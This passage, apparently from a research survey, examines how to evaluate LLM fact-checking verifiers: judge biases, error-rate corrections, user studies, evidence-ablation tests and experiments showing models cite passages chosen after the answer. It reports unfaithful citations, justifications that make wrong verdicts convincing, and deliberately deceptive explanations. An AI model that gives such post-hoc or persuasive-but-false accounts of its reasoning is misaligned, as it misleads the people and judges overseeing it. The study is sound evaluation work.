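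Some methods used a model to grade the whole answer against the reference, while others split the answer into statements and checked each one. The table gives Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is −1 if the score falls with every added level of error.

| Method | Model | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Grade for the whole answer | Prometheus-2 7B | −0.70 |
| Grade for the whole answer | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.86 |
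| Statement by statement (RAGAS) | GPT-4o-mini | −0.95 |
| Statement by statement, with an NLI model deciding | Llama 3.3 70B | −0.94 |

The fairest comparison is between the two rows for Llama 3.3 70B, where splitting the answer clearly helped. Prometheus-2, which Sahnan and colleagues used to grade Co-FactChecker's explanations, was the weakest of the six judges that graded whole answers. All six were open models with at most 70 billion parameters, so a frontier model might grade whole answers better.

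These results also depend on how realistic the planted errors are. An expert wrote competing versions for 20 of the questions, and two evaluators compared them with the generated versions without knowing which were which. In 66 of the 80 pairs that contained errors, neither version clearly won. But the evaluators' agreement was barely above chance (kappa 0.11), and an expert's deliberate errors may differ from those a verifier makes on its own.

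### What a judge needs to see

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gave judges the same texts with and without the source. In one example, a system answered that its passages didn't contain enough information to estimate the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this answer approved it all three times. When the judge also saw the passages, it flagged the answer because one passage gave a price per square foot.

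The same comparison on 1,100 statements from LLM-AggreFact, using Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, gave balanced accuracy between 56.5 and 58.7 without the document and between 77.5 and 79.5 with it. Claude Opus 4.8 cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash but couldn't make up for the missing document. A judge that grades a justification without its passages is therefore mostly grading how plausible it sounds.

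Giving an automatic judge a human-written reference can make it less accurate. On news summaries, a judge that saw the article had a balanced accuracy of 76.9. When Kumar and colleagues also gave it a correct reference summary, its balanced accuracy fell to 61.8, and the share of correct sentences it flagged rose from 31 to 70 percent. They think the judge treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported. Adding a reference helped on questions with a single correct answer. Both results come from one judge, but they are consistent with the earlier evidence that references are unreliable when a claim has several good refutations.

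An incomplete record can mislead a judge too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* had judges detect outdated clauses by comparing the old and new versions. Some judges also got a register of replaced clauses with some entries deleted. Five of six models caught fewer of the clauses missing from the register than they had without any register, and the sixth caught none either way. One model's detection rate fell from 41 to 7 percent, although these rates come from only six to nine clauses per model.

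In another test by Kumar and colleagues, a judge saw only the three source sentences closest to each statement, which made up 11 percent of the source. It found 98 percent as many errors as with the full source, with slightly more false alarms. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for each complaint reduced false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer and hardly changed the number of errors found. Of the 81 numerical predictions that Kumar and colleagues made in advance and tested, only 32 held, so their measurements are more useful than their theory.

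### Biases in LLM judges

LLM judges may favour text from their own model or model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that can process images and found that all the judges showed some preference for their own output, though GPT-4o's was relatively weak. Nine of 12 pairings of different Qwen models also showed a preference within the family.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) summarises 2025 work that found judges favour text from their own model family, even after adjusting for quality. But *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) re-analysed data from earlier work on "AI-AI bias" and found no detectable preference for a judge's own model. Its title suggests that models instead share a taste for model-written text in general. If so, using a judge from another company won't remove the bias.

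Choosing a judge from a different model family than the verifier is still sensible, since it takes little extra work. In Ghafoor and colleagues' study of reasoning graphs, the judges were also the models under test. Developers should also hide from the judge who wrote each text, because *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that authorship labels bias judges in both directions.

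Justifications can also score too high because they are fluent or padded. Mittal and Arike think their judges treated coherence as a sign of completeness. Gharsallah and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ramprasad and Wallace that filler like "the document discusses" raises the scores given by specialised checkers such as MiniCheck, while prompted language models are less affected. A developer can test for this by polishing or padding some justifications without changing any facts, then checking that the scores stay the same.

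Stricter instructions don't reliably fix a lenient automatic judge. When Verma told models to check legal citations more closely, the false-alarm rate rose by 1 to 25 percentage points.

### Correcting the count for an imperfect judge

Suppose a judge flags 200 of 1,000 justifications. During validation, it caught 70 percent of faulty justifications (its *sensitivity*) and cleared 90 percent of sound ones (its *specificity*). If θ is the true share of faulty justifications, the share it flags should be

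0.20 = 0.70 × θ + 0.10 × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a formula from 1978 that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to LLM judges:

θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 ≈ 0.17

| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 117 | 83 | 200 |
| Cleared | 50 | 750 | 800 |
| Total | 167 | 833 | 1,000 |

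So about 17 percent of the justifications are faulty, and only 117 of the judge's 200 flags (58 percent) are right. The formula corrects the total but can't identify the 83 wrong flags or the 50 faulty justifications that the judge did not flag.

A judge's flags become less reliable as the verifier writes fewer faulty justifications. If only 20 of the 1,000 justifications were faulty, the same judge would flag 14 of them and 98 sound ones, so one flag in eight would be right. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an extreme case in which one item in a thousand breaks the rules and a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the flags wrong.

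The corrected figure can also be very uncertain. If the 90 percent specificity was measured on 100 sound justifications, its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. The estimate for θ would then range from 5 to 22 percent, even if the sensitivity were known exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the formula becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because its denominator is then close to zero.

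A formula cannot correct the results of a judge that flags almost nothing. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge monitoring AI agents that handle transactions caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. It flagged nothing in one set of conversations, but because it misses so much, we can infer very little from that about how many defects there were.

The sensitivity and specificity must also hold for the justifications the developer wants to count. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the correction to estimate how often reviewers of scientific papers made similar points. Its judge had a sensitivity of 87 percent and a specificity of 97 percent on a labelled set built around AI reviews. The researchers had to assume, without testing, that these rates also held for pairs of human reviews. Rates from planted errors have the same problem, because a verifier's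 own errors may be harder to spot. Planted errors are good for comparing judges and finding the kinds of error they miss, but the correction needs human labels on a random sample of real justifications.

With such a sample, a developer can also use PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* compares with the older formula. It starts from the human labels and adjusts them:

estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate overall − judge's rate in the sample)

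Suppose people find 15 percent of the sample faulty, while the judge flags 18 percent of the sample and 20 percent overall. With λ = 1, the estimate is 17 percent. The method sets λ to reduce uncertainty, so a judge that adds little information gets little weight.

### Error verifiability

A justification can pass a judge's checks and still leave readers unable to tell a right verdict from a wrong one. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, call the ability to help with this *error verifiability*. A rater first sees only a question and a model's answer and says whether the answer is correct. In a second setting, the rater also sees the justification. The first judgment sorts the answers into four groups, and the measure is the average share of correct judgments in the second setting:

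*v*_bal = (*v*_FP + *v*_TN + *v*_FN + *v*_TP) / 4

The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, a set of exam questions, with language models as raters. The last column shows the results when a stronger model checked each statement in the justification and marked the problems it found.

| Group | Answer | Rater's judgment from the answer alone | Right with justification | Right with checked justification |
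|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP | Wrong | Accepted | 29% | 51% |
| TN | Wrong | Rejected | 68% | 82% |
| FN | Correct | Rejected | 59% | 56% |
| TP | Correct | Accepted | 94% | 96% |
| **Average (*v*_bal)** | | | **63%** | **71%** |

With equal weights, a rater who accepts everything gets a *v*_bal of only 50 percent, however accurate the model is. The first row is the most worrying. Raters who had already accepted a wrong answer still accepted it 71 percent of the time after reading the original justification.

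Zhu and colleagues also recruited 19 undergraduates to judge answers to 40 competition maths problems. The students were right in 127 of 152 judgments (83.6 percent) with the answer alone and 123 of 152 (80.9 percent) with the justification, which is no evidence of either harm or benefit. They could often work out the solution themselves. Language models that had to respond without reasoning improved from 55 to 85 percent with the justification, so justifications may help raters who would otherwise be guessing.

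More accurate models did not give more verifiable justifications. Training raised the accuracy of Tulu 3.1 8B on school maths by up to 56 percentage points, but *v*_bal barely changed. Training on human preferences lowered its score on wrong answers that had already fooled the raters, from 72 to 60 percent. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this training makes wrong answers sound more convincing. The most accurate models also tended to have the lowest *v*_bal, though this may be partly because strong models fail mainly on hard questions, where any rater would struggle.

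Adding information reliably helped, but rewriting justifications in a clearer style or hedging the answers that a model was least confident about did not. For maths, comparing a response with the model's other attempts and pointing out disagreements raised *v*_bal by 2 to 8 points. On factual questions, the statement checks raised it by 3 to 9 points. A reader can find a mistake in a calculation by following it, but a factual justification mostly consists of further claims that someone has to check.

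### Do justifications help people reject wrong verdicts?

A justification can make a false verdict more persuasive. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which deceptive explanations influenced beliefs more than either deceptive labels alone or honest explanations did. The researchers designed the deceptive explanations to mislead, so an ordinary verifier's explanations may not have the same effect.

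In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary AI explanations. They gave 208 people eight claims with a language model's verdicts, half of which were wrong. One group saw explanations of the verdict, another saw explanations of why the model was uncertain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. Everyone could open two evidence documents. Participants then chose between using the verdict and doing more research.

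| | Verdict explanation | Uncertainty explanation | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Accepted wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Opened all the evidence documents | 57% | 55% | 83% |

Verdict explanations may have made people slightly more willing to accept any verdict, right or wrong, but the differences in acceptance were not statistically significant. The explanations didn't help people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. People who saw either kind of explanation were less likely to open all the evidence, although only three of the 208 participants opened none of it. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence protected people from relying too much on the explanations. This is plausible, but every group had that access, so the experiment can't confirm it. In earlier studies that supplied evidence as links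 to outside pages, people followed the links only 10 to 28 percent of the time.

Two other studies more directly compared the effects of showing people explanations and showing them evidence. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers against PDF documents faster with retrieved passages or AI explanations than with the PDF alone, but the explanations led them to miss more wrong answers. Across ten experiments in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people rated the accuracy of AI-written sentences. Labels and confidence scores led them to rely too much on the AI, but search results and short extracts from the evidence did not.

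It is therefore probably safest to show readers the relevant passages and let them form an opinion before they see the verdict. This loses some of the time a verifier is supposed to save. *To Believe or Not To Believe* suggests that, for complex questions, sending people to the whole document may be even more accurate.

### What fact-checkers ask for

Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025), in *Show Me the Work*, interviewed ten professional fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents. Their main requirement was that someone else should be able to repeat the check. As one of them put it, "Our work has to be shown." They wanted a justification to include

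- links to the sources, and the specific part of each source that matters, such as a single second of a manipulated video
- the steps taken, including the search terms and the reasons for choosing some sources over others
- the reason for any uncertainty, for example that a scientist behind a report has had papers retracted
- information about the verifier's training data, including which languages it covers.

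They weren't satisfied with a confidence percentage, and one asked, "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" Several also worried that a technical account of the model would be too complicated to use, and one journalist recalled a tool whose explanation was a 20-page academic paper on deep learning. They preferred a description in terms of their own work, such as which posts a tool had searched and how it had narrowed them down.

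These requirements go well beyond evidence support but don't quite amount to process faithfulness. The fact-checkers acknowledged that their articles leave out some of the research and present the rest in a tidier order. Readers can repeat the published steps even if the fact-checker first found the answer in a different way.

Software can log the verifier's searches and the pages it opens without relying on the model's own account. A fact-checker could use this log to retrace the research and notice sources that the justification left out, but couldn't tell from it whether the opened pages determined the verdict.

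## Removing the cited evidence to see whether the verdict changes

An experimenter can apply erasure, the method Jacovi and Goldberg describe, by deleting the sentences a justification cites and rerunning the verifier.

### Fact-Ablated Evaluation

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, turned this idea into a test called Fact-Ablated Evaluation (FAE). The verifier gets a claim and a numbered list of sentences, and it returns a verdict with the numbers of the sentences it relied on. The test has four steps:

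1. Record the verdict and the cited sentences (round 0).
2. Delete the cited sentences.
3. Give the verifier the same claim with the remaining sentences, and record its new verdict and citations.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been four rounds of deletion.

A verifier that relies only on the evidence should switch to "not enough information" when the decisive sentences are removed. Deng and colleagues give the example of the claim that Queen is a British rock band formed in London, which sentence 1 of the document supports. With sentence 1 deleted, a verifier may still answer "supported" and cite sentence 7, which doesn't establish the claim.

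Let *a*ᵣ be the share of verdicts in round *r* that match the claim's original label, and let *R* be the number of the last round. Deng and colleagues first divide by the starting accuracy, *g*ᵣ = *a*ᵣ / *a*₀, and then calculate three scores:

- Immediate Sensitivity: *IS* = 1 − *g*₁
- End-State Retention: *ER* = 1 − *g*_R
- Ideal Offset: *IO* = 1 − (*a*₁ + … + *a*_R) / *R*

Higher is better for all three, despite the names of the last two. Here is an example:

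| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy *a*ᵣ | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Share of accuracy kept *g*ᵣ | 1 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

*IS* is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and *ER* is 1 − 0.30 = 0.70. The mean accuracy over rounds 1 to 4 is 1.18 / 4 = 0.295, so *IO* is about 0.71.

*IO* uses the raw accuracies, which favours weak verifiers. If two verifiers never change a verdict, one that is right on 40 percent of claims gets an *IO* of 0.60, while one that is right on 90 percent gets 0.10. *IS* and *ER* are therefore better for comparing verifiers.

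### How much accuracy survived

Deng and colleagues tested four off-the-shelf models on FEVER (claims checked against Wikipedia), SciFact (scientific claims and paper abstracts), Climate-FEVER and Check-COVID. They used only claims whose correct label is "supported" or "refuted".

On FEVER, *IS* was 43.8 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, 54.9 for GPT-4o-mini and 75.2 for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite. So with the cited sentences deleted, Llama kept about 56 percent of its accuracy, GPT-4o-mini 45 percent and Gemini 25 percent. Llama was right on 83 percent of the claims before the deletion and still gave the original label for 47 percent afterwards.

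The table shows the share of accuracy that each model kept after the first and the fourth deletion.

| Verifier | FEVER | SciFact | Climate-FEVER | Check-COVID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56%, then 32% | 52%, then 7% | 63%, then 27% | 55%, then 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45%, then 22% | 37%, then 1% | 25%, then 3% | 34%, then 3% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 33%, then 5% | 26%, then 0% | 20%, then 0% | 31%, then 0% |
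| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 25%, then 2% | 24%, then 2% | 26%, then 3% | 29%, then 4% |

Deng and colleagues overstate their results when they conclude that current models rely more on parametric knowledge than on the evidence. Only Llama kept more than half of its accuracy after the first deletion, and in 11 of the 16 combinations the model kept at most 5 percent of its accuracy by the fourth deletion.

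### What a stable verdict shows

Deleting sentences from a prompt doesn't change what a model has memorized. If Gemini had reached a quarter of its correct FEVER verdicts from memory alone, those verdicts should have survived all four deletions, but almost none did. Most of the verdicts that survived only the first deletion probably relied on other sentences in the document.

The models' citations also suggest that removing the cited sentences left some evidence behind. On FEVER, the four models cited between 65 and 70 percent of the sentences that annotators had marked as evidence, so about a third of the marked sentences remained in round 1. On Climate-FEVER, Gemini cited only 38 percent. Even more evidence may have remained, because annotators often mark only enough sentences to settle a claim.

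But leftover evidence doesn't explain the differences between models. On FEVER, Llama missed 31 percent of the marked sentences and Gemini missed 33 percent, yet Llama kept more than twice as much of its accuracy when the cited evidence was removed.

The fourth round measures memory better than the first, but it can still underestimate or overestimate it. A model may need some related text before it commits to what it remembers, as in the Queen example, and much of that text is gone by round 4. Deng and colleagues also saw verifiers cite nothing or cite sentence numbers that didn't exist. The next round then deletes nothing, so any evidence the verifier overlooked stays in the prompt.

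After evidence is removed, people can check whether the remaining text still settles the claim. In *Fact Checking with Insufficient Evidence*, Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2022) deleted phrases and sentences from evidence and asked annotators whether the missing part mattered. The models they tested detected 63 percent of the important omissions when the missing part was a date, but only 21 percent when it was an adverbial modifier.

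Unless people check the evidence labeled "insufficient", some of it will be sufficient. For *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (Qiu, Han and Huang, 2026), two annotators reviewed 250 passages that a program had selected as related to a claim but insufficient to settle it. They rejected 10.8 percent because the passage did settle the claim or the example was ambiguous or invalid.

A verdict can also stay the same for reasons other than memory. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) tested whether models that match patients to clinical trials would reverse a rejection after the patient's record was edited to remove their stated reasons. GPT-5 reversed its decision in 59.5 percent of the valid cases and GPT-4.1 in 65.0 percent. Remembered facts probably don't explain the remaining cases, because these decisions depend on the details of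 one patient's record. Factors the models didn't list may have influenced the decisions, or some of the edits may have failed despite an automatic check.

Finally, a model can use the cited evidence and still reach the same verdict without it. Suppose a verifier rejects the Facebook hoax because of passage 9, but has also memorized PolitiFact's article. When an experimenter deletes passage 9, the verifier still answers "refuted" from memory. FAE can't distinguish this verifier from one that ignored passage 9.

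Backups of this kind are probably common. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2026) tested models on claims with and without the correct evidence, allowing only "supports" or "refutes" as answers. On Climate-FEVER, Llama-3.1-70B had an accuracy of 0.83 without evidence and 0.84 with it. On FEVEROUS, which has complex claims based on Wikipedia text and tables, evidence raised its accuracy from 0.62 to 0.82. The 0.83 accuracy without evidence on Climate-FEVER overstates what the model remembers. The published recall figures imply that about seven in ten of those claims have the same label, so always giving that answer would score about 0.7.

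*Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides more direct evidence that memory interferes with abstention. It found that models abstain more reliably on incomplete evidence if their pretraining suppressed factual recall. Some verdicts therefore probably survive deletion because of memory, but the share that survives is a poor estimate of how many verdicts originally came from memory.

### What a changed verdict shows

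A fall in accuracy can be misleading too. FAE treats a switch from "supported" to "refuted" the same as a switch to "not enough information". In the worked example, *IS* would be 0.50 even if every changed verdict had become the opposite one. This could happen if a verifier confuses evidence that doesn't mention a fact with evidence that refutes it, which *LLMpedia* (2026) warns a model tends to do without an explicit rule against it.

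Deng and colleagues therefore counted direct switches between "supported" and "refuted". The highest rate was 2.98 percent, for Llama on SciFact, so such switches hardly affect their results. Another verifier might switch more often, so anyone who uses FAE should report this rate with the scores.

A more serious problem is that some verifiers abstain too easily. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) found 34 claims that their system had wrongly labelled "not enough information". The model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained in 15 of those cases, and the system's validation rules overturned a definite verdict in the other 18. In one case, the model concluded in its reasoning that a claim about Labor Day was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed that verdict, a rule changed it to "not enough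 information".

A verifier like this would look sensitive to any deletion. Gemini may be an example. It kept the least accuracy on FEVER, but it was right on only 49 percent of Climate-FEVER claims even with all the evidence.

Two inexpensive controls would help:

- Run the verifier twice on the unaltered text. Pavlíček and colleagues found that identical requests can receive different verdicts, so some changes after a deletion are just noise.
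- Delete the same number of sentences that the verifier *didn't* cite. If the verdict changes as often as it does when the cited sentences go, the citations say little about what the verifier relied on.

The text that remains after the removal also matters. Qiu and colleagues trained verifiers on examples in which a placeholder replaced missing evidence. These verifiers detected the placeholder every time but never detected that a related passage was insufficient. Deleting the whole document may therefore show only that a verifier can detect an empty document.

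### Looking inside the model

Deng and colleagues also looked for signs of memory in the model's internal activity. They ran the task with the evidence and with only the claim, and in each condition selected the most active neurons that together made up 90 percent of the total activation. The two sets overlapped by 73.3 percent. They take the neurons selected only in the claim-only condition as a sign of parametric knowledge that may compete with the evidence.

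This is weak evidence of competition. The two prompts differ in length, content and instructions, so some difference in activity is inevitable. The neurons specific to the claim-only condition were also, by definition, not among the most active when the model had evidence.

Their second analysis is more informative because it follows the model through the deletions. They recorded the hidden state, a list of numbers that summarises the model's processing, just before the model started its answer. Let *h*⁽⁰⁾ be this state with all the evidence, *h*⁽ʳ⁾ the state after *r* deletions, and *h*⁽ᴷ⁾ the state with only the claim. They calculated

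cos(*h*⁽ʳ⁾ − *h*⁽⁰⁾, *h*⁽ᴷ⁾ − *h*⁽⁰⁾)

which is 1 if the deletions move the state exactly towards the claim-only state and 0 if they move it at a right angle. The value rose with each deletion on FEVER, SciFact and Check-COVID. It hardly rose in a version of the model that they had trained to abstain when evidence was missing.

The drift is consistent with a return to memory, but it may also partly reflect that each deletion makes the prompt more like one with no document. On SciFact, the value rose only from 0.427 to 0.456, while Llama's accuracy fell to 7 percent of its starting level. Because the hidden state moved towards "memory" while the model stopped giving its original verdicts, that movement can't be a reliable sign that the verdicts come from memory. Stronger evidence would require changing the hidden state directly and checking whether the verdict changes with it.

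### Newer models and different instructions

The four models in the FAE experiment are well behind the current frontier. More recent experiments cover some newer models, but with different methods.

*Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* replaced all the annotated evidence for 300 AVeriTeC claims with passages written for other claims. Single models and a multi-role procedure still gave a definite verdict on 7 to 14 percent of the claims. This is far less than the accuracy that remained after the first deletion in FAE, probably in part because this experiment left no relevant evidence. The researchers don't count these verdicts as clear errors, because a model may be able to reach the right verdict without the evidence.

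Larger models may appear better grounded just because they are more cautious. In the same study, a model with 27 billion parameters abstained far more often than one with 9 billion from the same family, even when both had the evidence. The larger model was right on 156 claims and the smaller one on 186.

The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, asked five models factual questions and gave them a sentence with a false answer. The table shows how often three of the models adopted the false answer.

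| Situation | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model first answered from memory, then saw the sentence | 84% | 85% | 53% |
| Instruction to use only the document | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Instruction to use its own knowledge | 6% | 8% | 71% |

In the first situation, the rate for GPT-5.5 fell from 95 percent on the most obscure third of the facts to 71 percent on the best-known third. The test used questions rather than claims to verify, but the results suggest that a deletion test measures a model together with its prompt. Bakke and Heggelund (2025) found in *(Fact) Check Your Bias* that Llama 3.1 gave a verdict from memory on about half of the claims when asked to fact-check without evidence. A developer should therefore run FAE with the exact prompt that the finished verifier will use.

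### Should a verifier that knows the answer abstain?

FAE assumes that a verdict should change to "not enough information" when its evidence is removed, even if the model could correctly label the claim true from memory. The label then describes the supplied passages, not what is known about the claim. Qiu and colleagues define the label this way, and the definition suits a verifier that cites sources, because a reader can check a passage but not a model's memory, which may be outdated or wrong.

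A reasonable objection to this rule is that memory is often accurate, so forcing a capable model to abstain whenever a search fails would lose many correct verdicts. *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval* (2026) treats verification from memory as a method in its own right. Across nine datasets, GPT-4.1 without retrieval averaged 84.0 on a 100-point measure of precision and recall, compared with 76.5 for the much smaller Phi-4-mini with retrieval. Memory can also protect a verifier from false or planted sources.

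But the verifier could label the claim as unsettled by the passages and separately give a verdict based on its training, instead of abstaining or citing a source it didn't use. Keeping the verdict and attaching an irrelevant sentence, as in the Queen example, is wrong under either rule.

### Altering the evidence

Removing a passage can fail to reveal its influence if the model can reach the same verdict from memory. An experimenter can also edit the passage to support a different verdict than the model's memory does, so that the answer shows which one the model followed.

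In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) first asked models for a verdict on each claim several times without evidence. They counted a model as confident if all its answers agreed. When the model was right, they gave it evidence that GPT-4o had altered to contradict the truth, either by replacing key names or changing the meaning more broadly. When the model was wrong, they gave it the real evidence. The table shows results for confident verdicts.

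| Verifier | Kept a correct verdict despite false evidence | Corrected a wrong verdict given real evidence |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56% | 44% |
| Qwen3-32B | 51% | 30% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 30% | 31% |

Sun and colleagues count a high figure in the first column as a success because the verifier resisted misinformation, but by FAE's standard it is a failure because the verdict didn't follow the evidence. The second column is easier to interpret because both standards require a verifier to accept accurate evidence. In that column, even the best model corrected fewer than half of its confident errors.

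GPT-4o-mini changed 60 percent of its correct verdicts but only 25 percent of its wrong ones, so neither "evidence-bound" nor "stubborn" describes it overall. The claims it got wrong may be harder, and the altered passages may be more direct than real evidence. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model did better than the 8-billion-parameter one on both measures.

The result also depends on how convincingly the evidence is altered. Jeripity Venkata compares two earlier studies in which models ignored passages with swapped names about 47 percent of the time but followed fluent counter-evidence about 96 percent of the time. A model that rejects a clumsy edit might still have relied on the original passage. But *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, a 2026 test with altered medical evidence, found that models adopted the evidence's conclusions even when they violated safety or common sense.

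*Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a scoring method that would also improve FAE. It overwrites one or two values in a table and sorts the answers into three groups: those that match the altered table, those that match the real value, and other errors. An answer that matches the real value is good evidence that the model relied on memory, because that value is no longer in the table. Fact-checkers could use the same groups for claims about statistics if they change every passage that mentions the figure.

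### Scoring each passage

FAE deletes all the cited sentences at once, so it doesn't show how much each one contributed. Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, estimated this with two general methods for explaining predictions, LIME and SHAP. Both run the verifier on many subsets of the passages while keeping the claim fixed. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the results. SHAP estimates each passage's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that passage joins the others, over all possible orders. Both express the prediction as

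prediction ≈ baseline + the sum of the passages' contributions

Suppose a verifier gives these probabilities that the Facebook claim is false:

| Passages supplied | Probability of "refuted" |
|---|---|
| None | 0.20 |
| Passage 9 | 0.90 |
| Passage 10 | 0.90 |
| Both | 0.90 |

Deleting either passage alone changes nothing. Passage 9 adds 0.70 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Passage 10 also gets 0.35, and the two values plus the baseline of 0.20 add up to 0.90. SHAP therefore credits both passages, even though either one would be enough.

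But SHAP doesn't solve the problem that the model may be able to reach the same verdict from memory. If the model gives "refuted" a probability of 0.90 whether it sees both passages, one or neither, the baseline is 0.90 and both contributions are zero, whether or not the model used the passages when it had them.

A high baseline doesn't necessarily reflect memory either. Bussotti and colleagues warn that it also includes the model's default answers. When RoBERTa, a small fine-tuned model, labelled FEVEROUS claims "supported", only the baseline clearly differed from zero. They suggest that the model chose "supported" whenever it found nothing to refute the claim. For Llama-3.1-70B, the passages contributed substantially, which fits the idea that larger models make more use of evidence. That result is only a rough indication, because the researchers could run just 100 samples per claim, compared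 with 500 for the smaller models.

Neither method was applied to GPT-4.1 mini or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, because each would have taken hundreds of paid requests per claim. FAE needs only five. When there are few passages, however, a developer can run the model on every combination and calculate the Shapley values exactly. Five passages have 32 subsets, so this is affordable for a small sample of claims even with an expensive model.

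## Testing whether a citation was added after the answer

Deleting the cited evidence can show whether a verdict depends on it, but not how the model chose its citations. To study that choice, researchers copy a few words from a model's answer into a passage that the answer did not cite, then ask the question again. A model that cites the passage it used should keep its original citation, while one that writes its answer first and then looks for a passage with similar words may well cite the altered one.

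The two main planting experiments used question answering, so their results apply more directly to a justification's individual sentences than to its verdict.

### The planting experiment

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, who plays the Joker in *Batman: The Dark Knight*. The experiment has three steps:

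1. The model receives five passages and has to end every sentence with exactly one citation. It answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger.
2. A program selects the four consecutive words of that sentence with the most characters, in this case "Heath Ledger plays the". It adds them to the end of passage 4, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentions neither Ledger nor the film.
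3. The model receives the same question with the altered passage. It gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

Passage 1 was still available and still supported the answer. A second answer may be worded differently, so the program finds the sentence that shares the most words with the original sentence and checks which passage that sentence cites.

### What "up to 57 percent" measures

Khan and Bhuyan adapted this test from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025). Wallat, Heuss and colleagues ran it on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that the company Cohere trained to write answers with citations. They used Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real users' questions that can be answered from Wikipedia. Command R+ attaches citations to short phrases, typically about four tokens long, and can cite several documents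 for the same phrase.

The experimenters planted these phrases in three kinds of documents. They discarded every case where the new answer did not repeat the phrase, because they could no longer compare its citations.

| Document that received the phrase | All cases | Phrase repeated | Altered document cited | Share of repeated | Share of all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for a different question | 1,344 | 936 | 116 | 12% | 9% |
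| Relevant according to the model, but uncited | 702 | 476 | 273 | 57% | 39% |
| Cited for a different phrase | 829 | 525 | 290 | 55% | 35% |

Wallat and colleagues summarise this as up to 57 percent of citations lacking faithfulness, but the experiment measures how often a model cites a document after a phrase is planted in it, not what share of its ordinary citations are unfaithful. In one example, the model named Carl Weathers as the actor who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky* and cited documents 1 and 2. After the experimenters added his name to a document about a speech by Richard Nixon, the model cited that document along with the original two. The new citation is clearly bad, but the original two may have been faithful.

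The 57 percent figure is also the highest of three results and excludes the discarded cases. If those cases count as failures to attract a citation, it falls to 39 percent.

### Subtracting the citations that would have appeared anyway

A model might cite an altered passage even without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore also measured how often it did so and subtracted that rate:

attributable rate = share of cases citing the passage with the words planted − share citing it without them

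The table shows how this works for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on NQ.

| Passage that received the words | What counts as a citation | With the words | Without them | Attributable rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved for this question, but uncited | For the same sentence | 14.0% | 0% | 14.0 points |
| Retrieved for a different question | For the same sentence | 10.8% | 0% | 10.8 points |
| Cited for a different sentence | Anywhere in the answer | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 points |
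| Cited for a different sentence | For the same sentence | 13.0% | 0% | 13.0 points |

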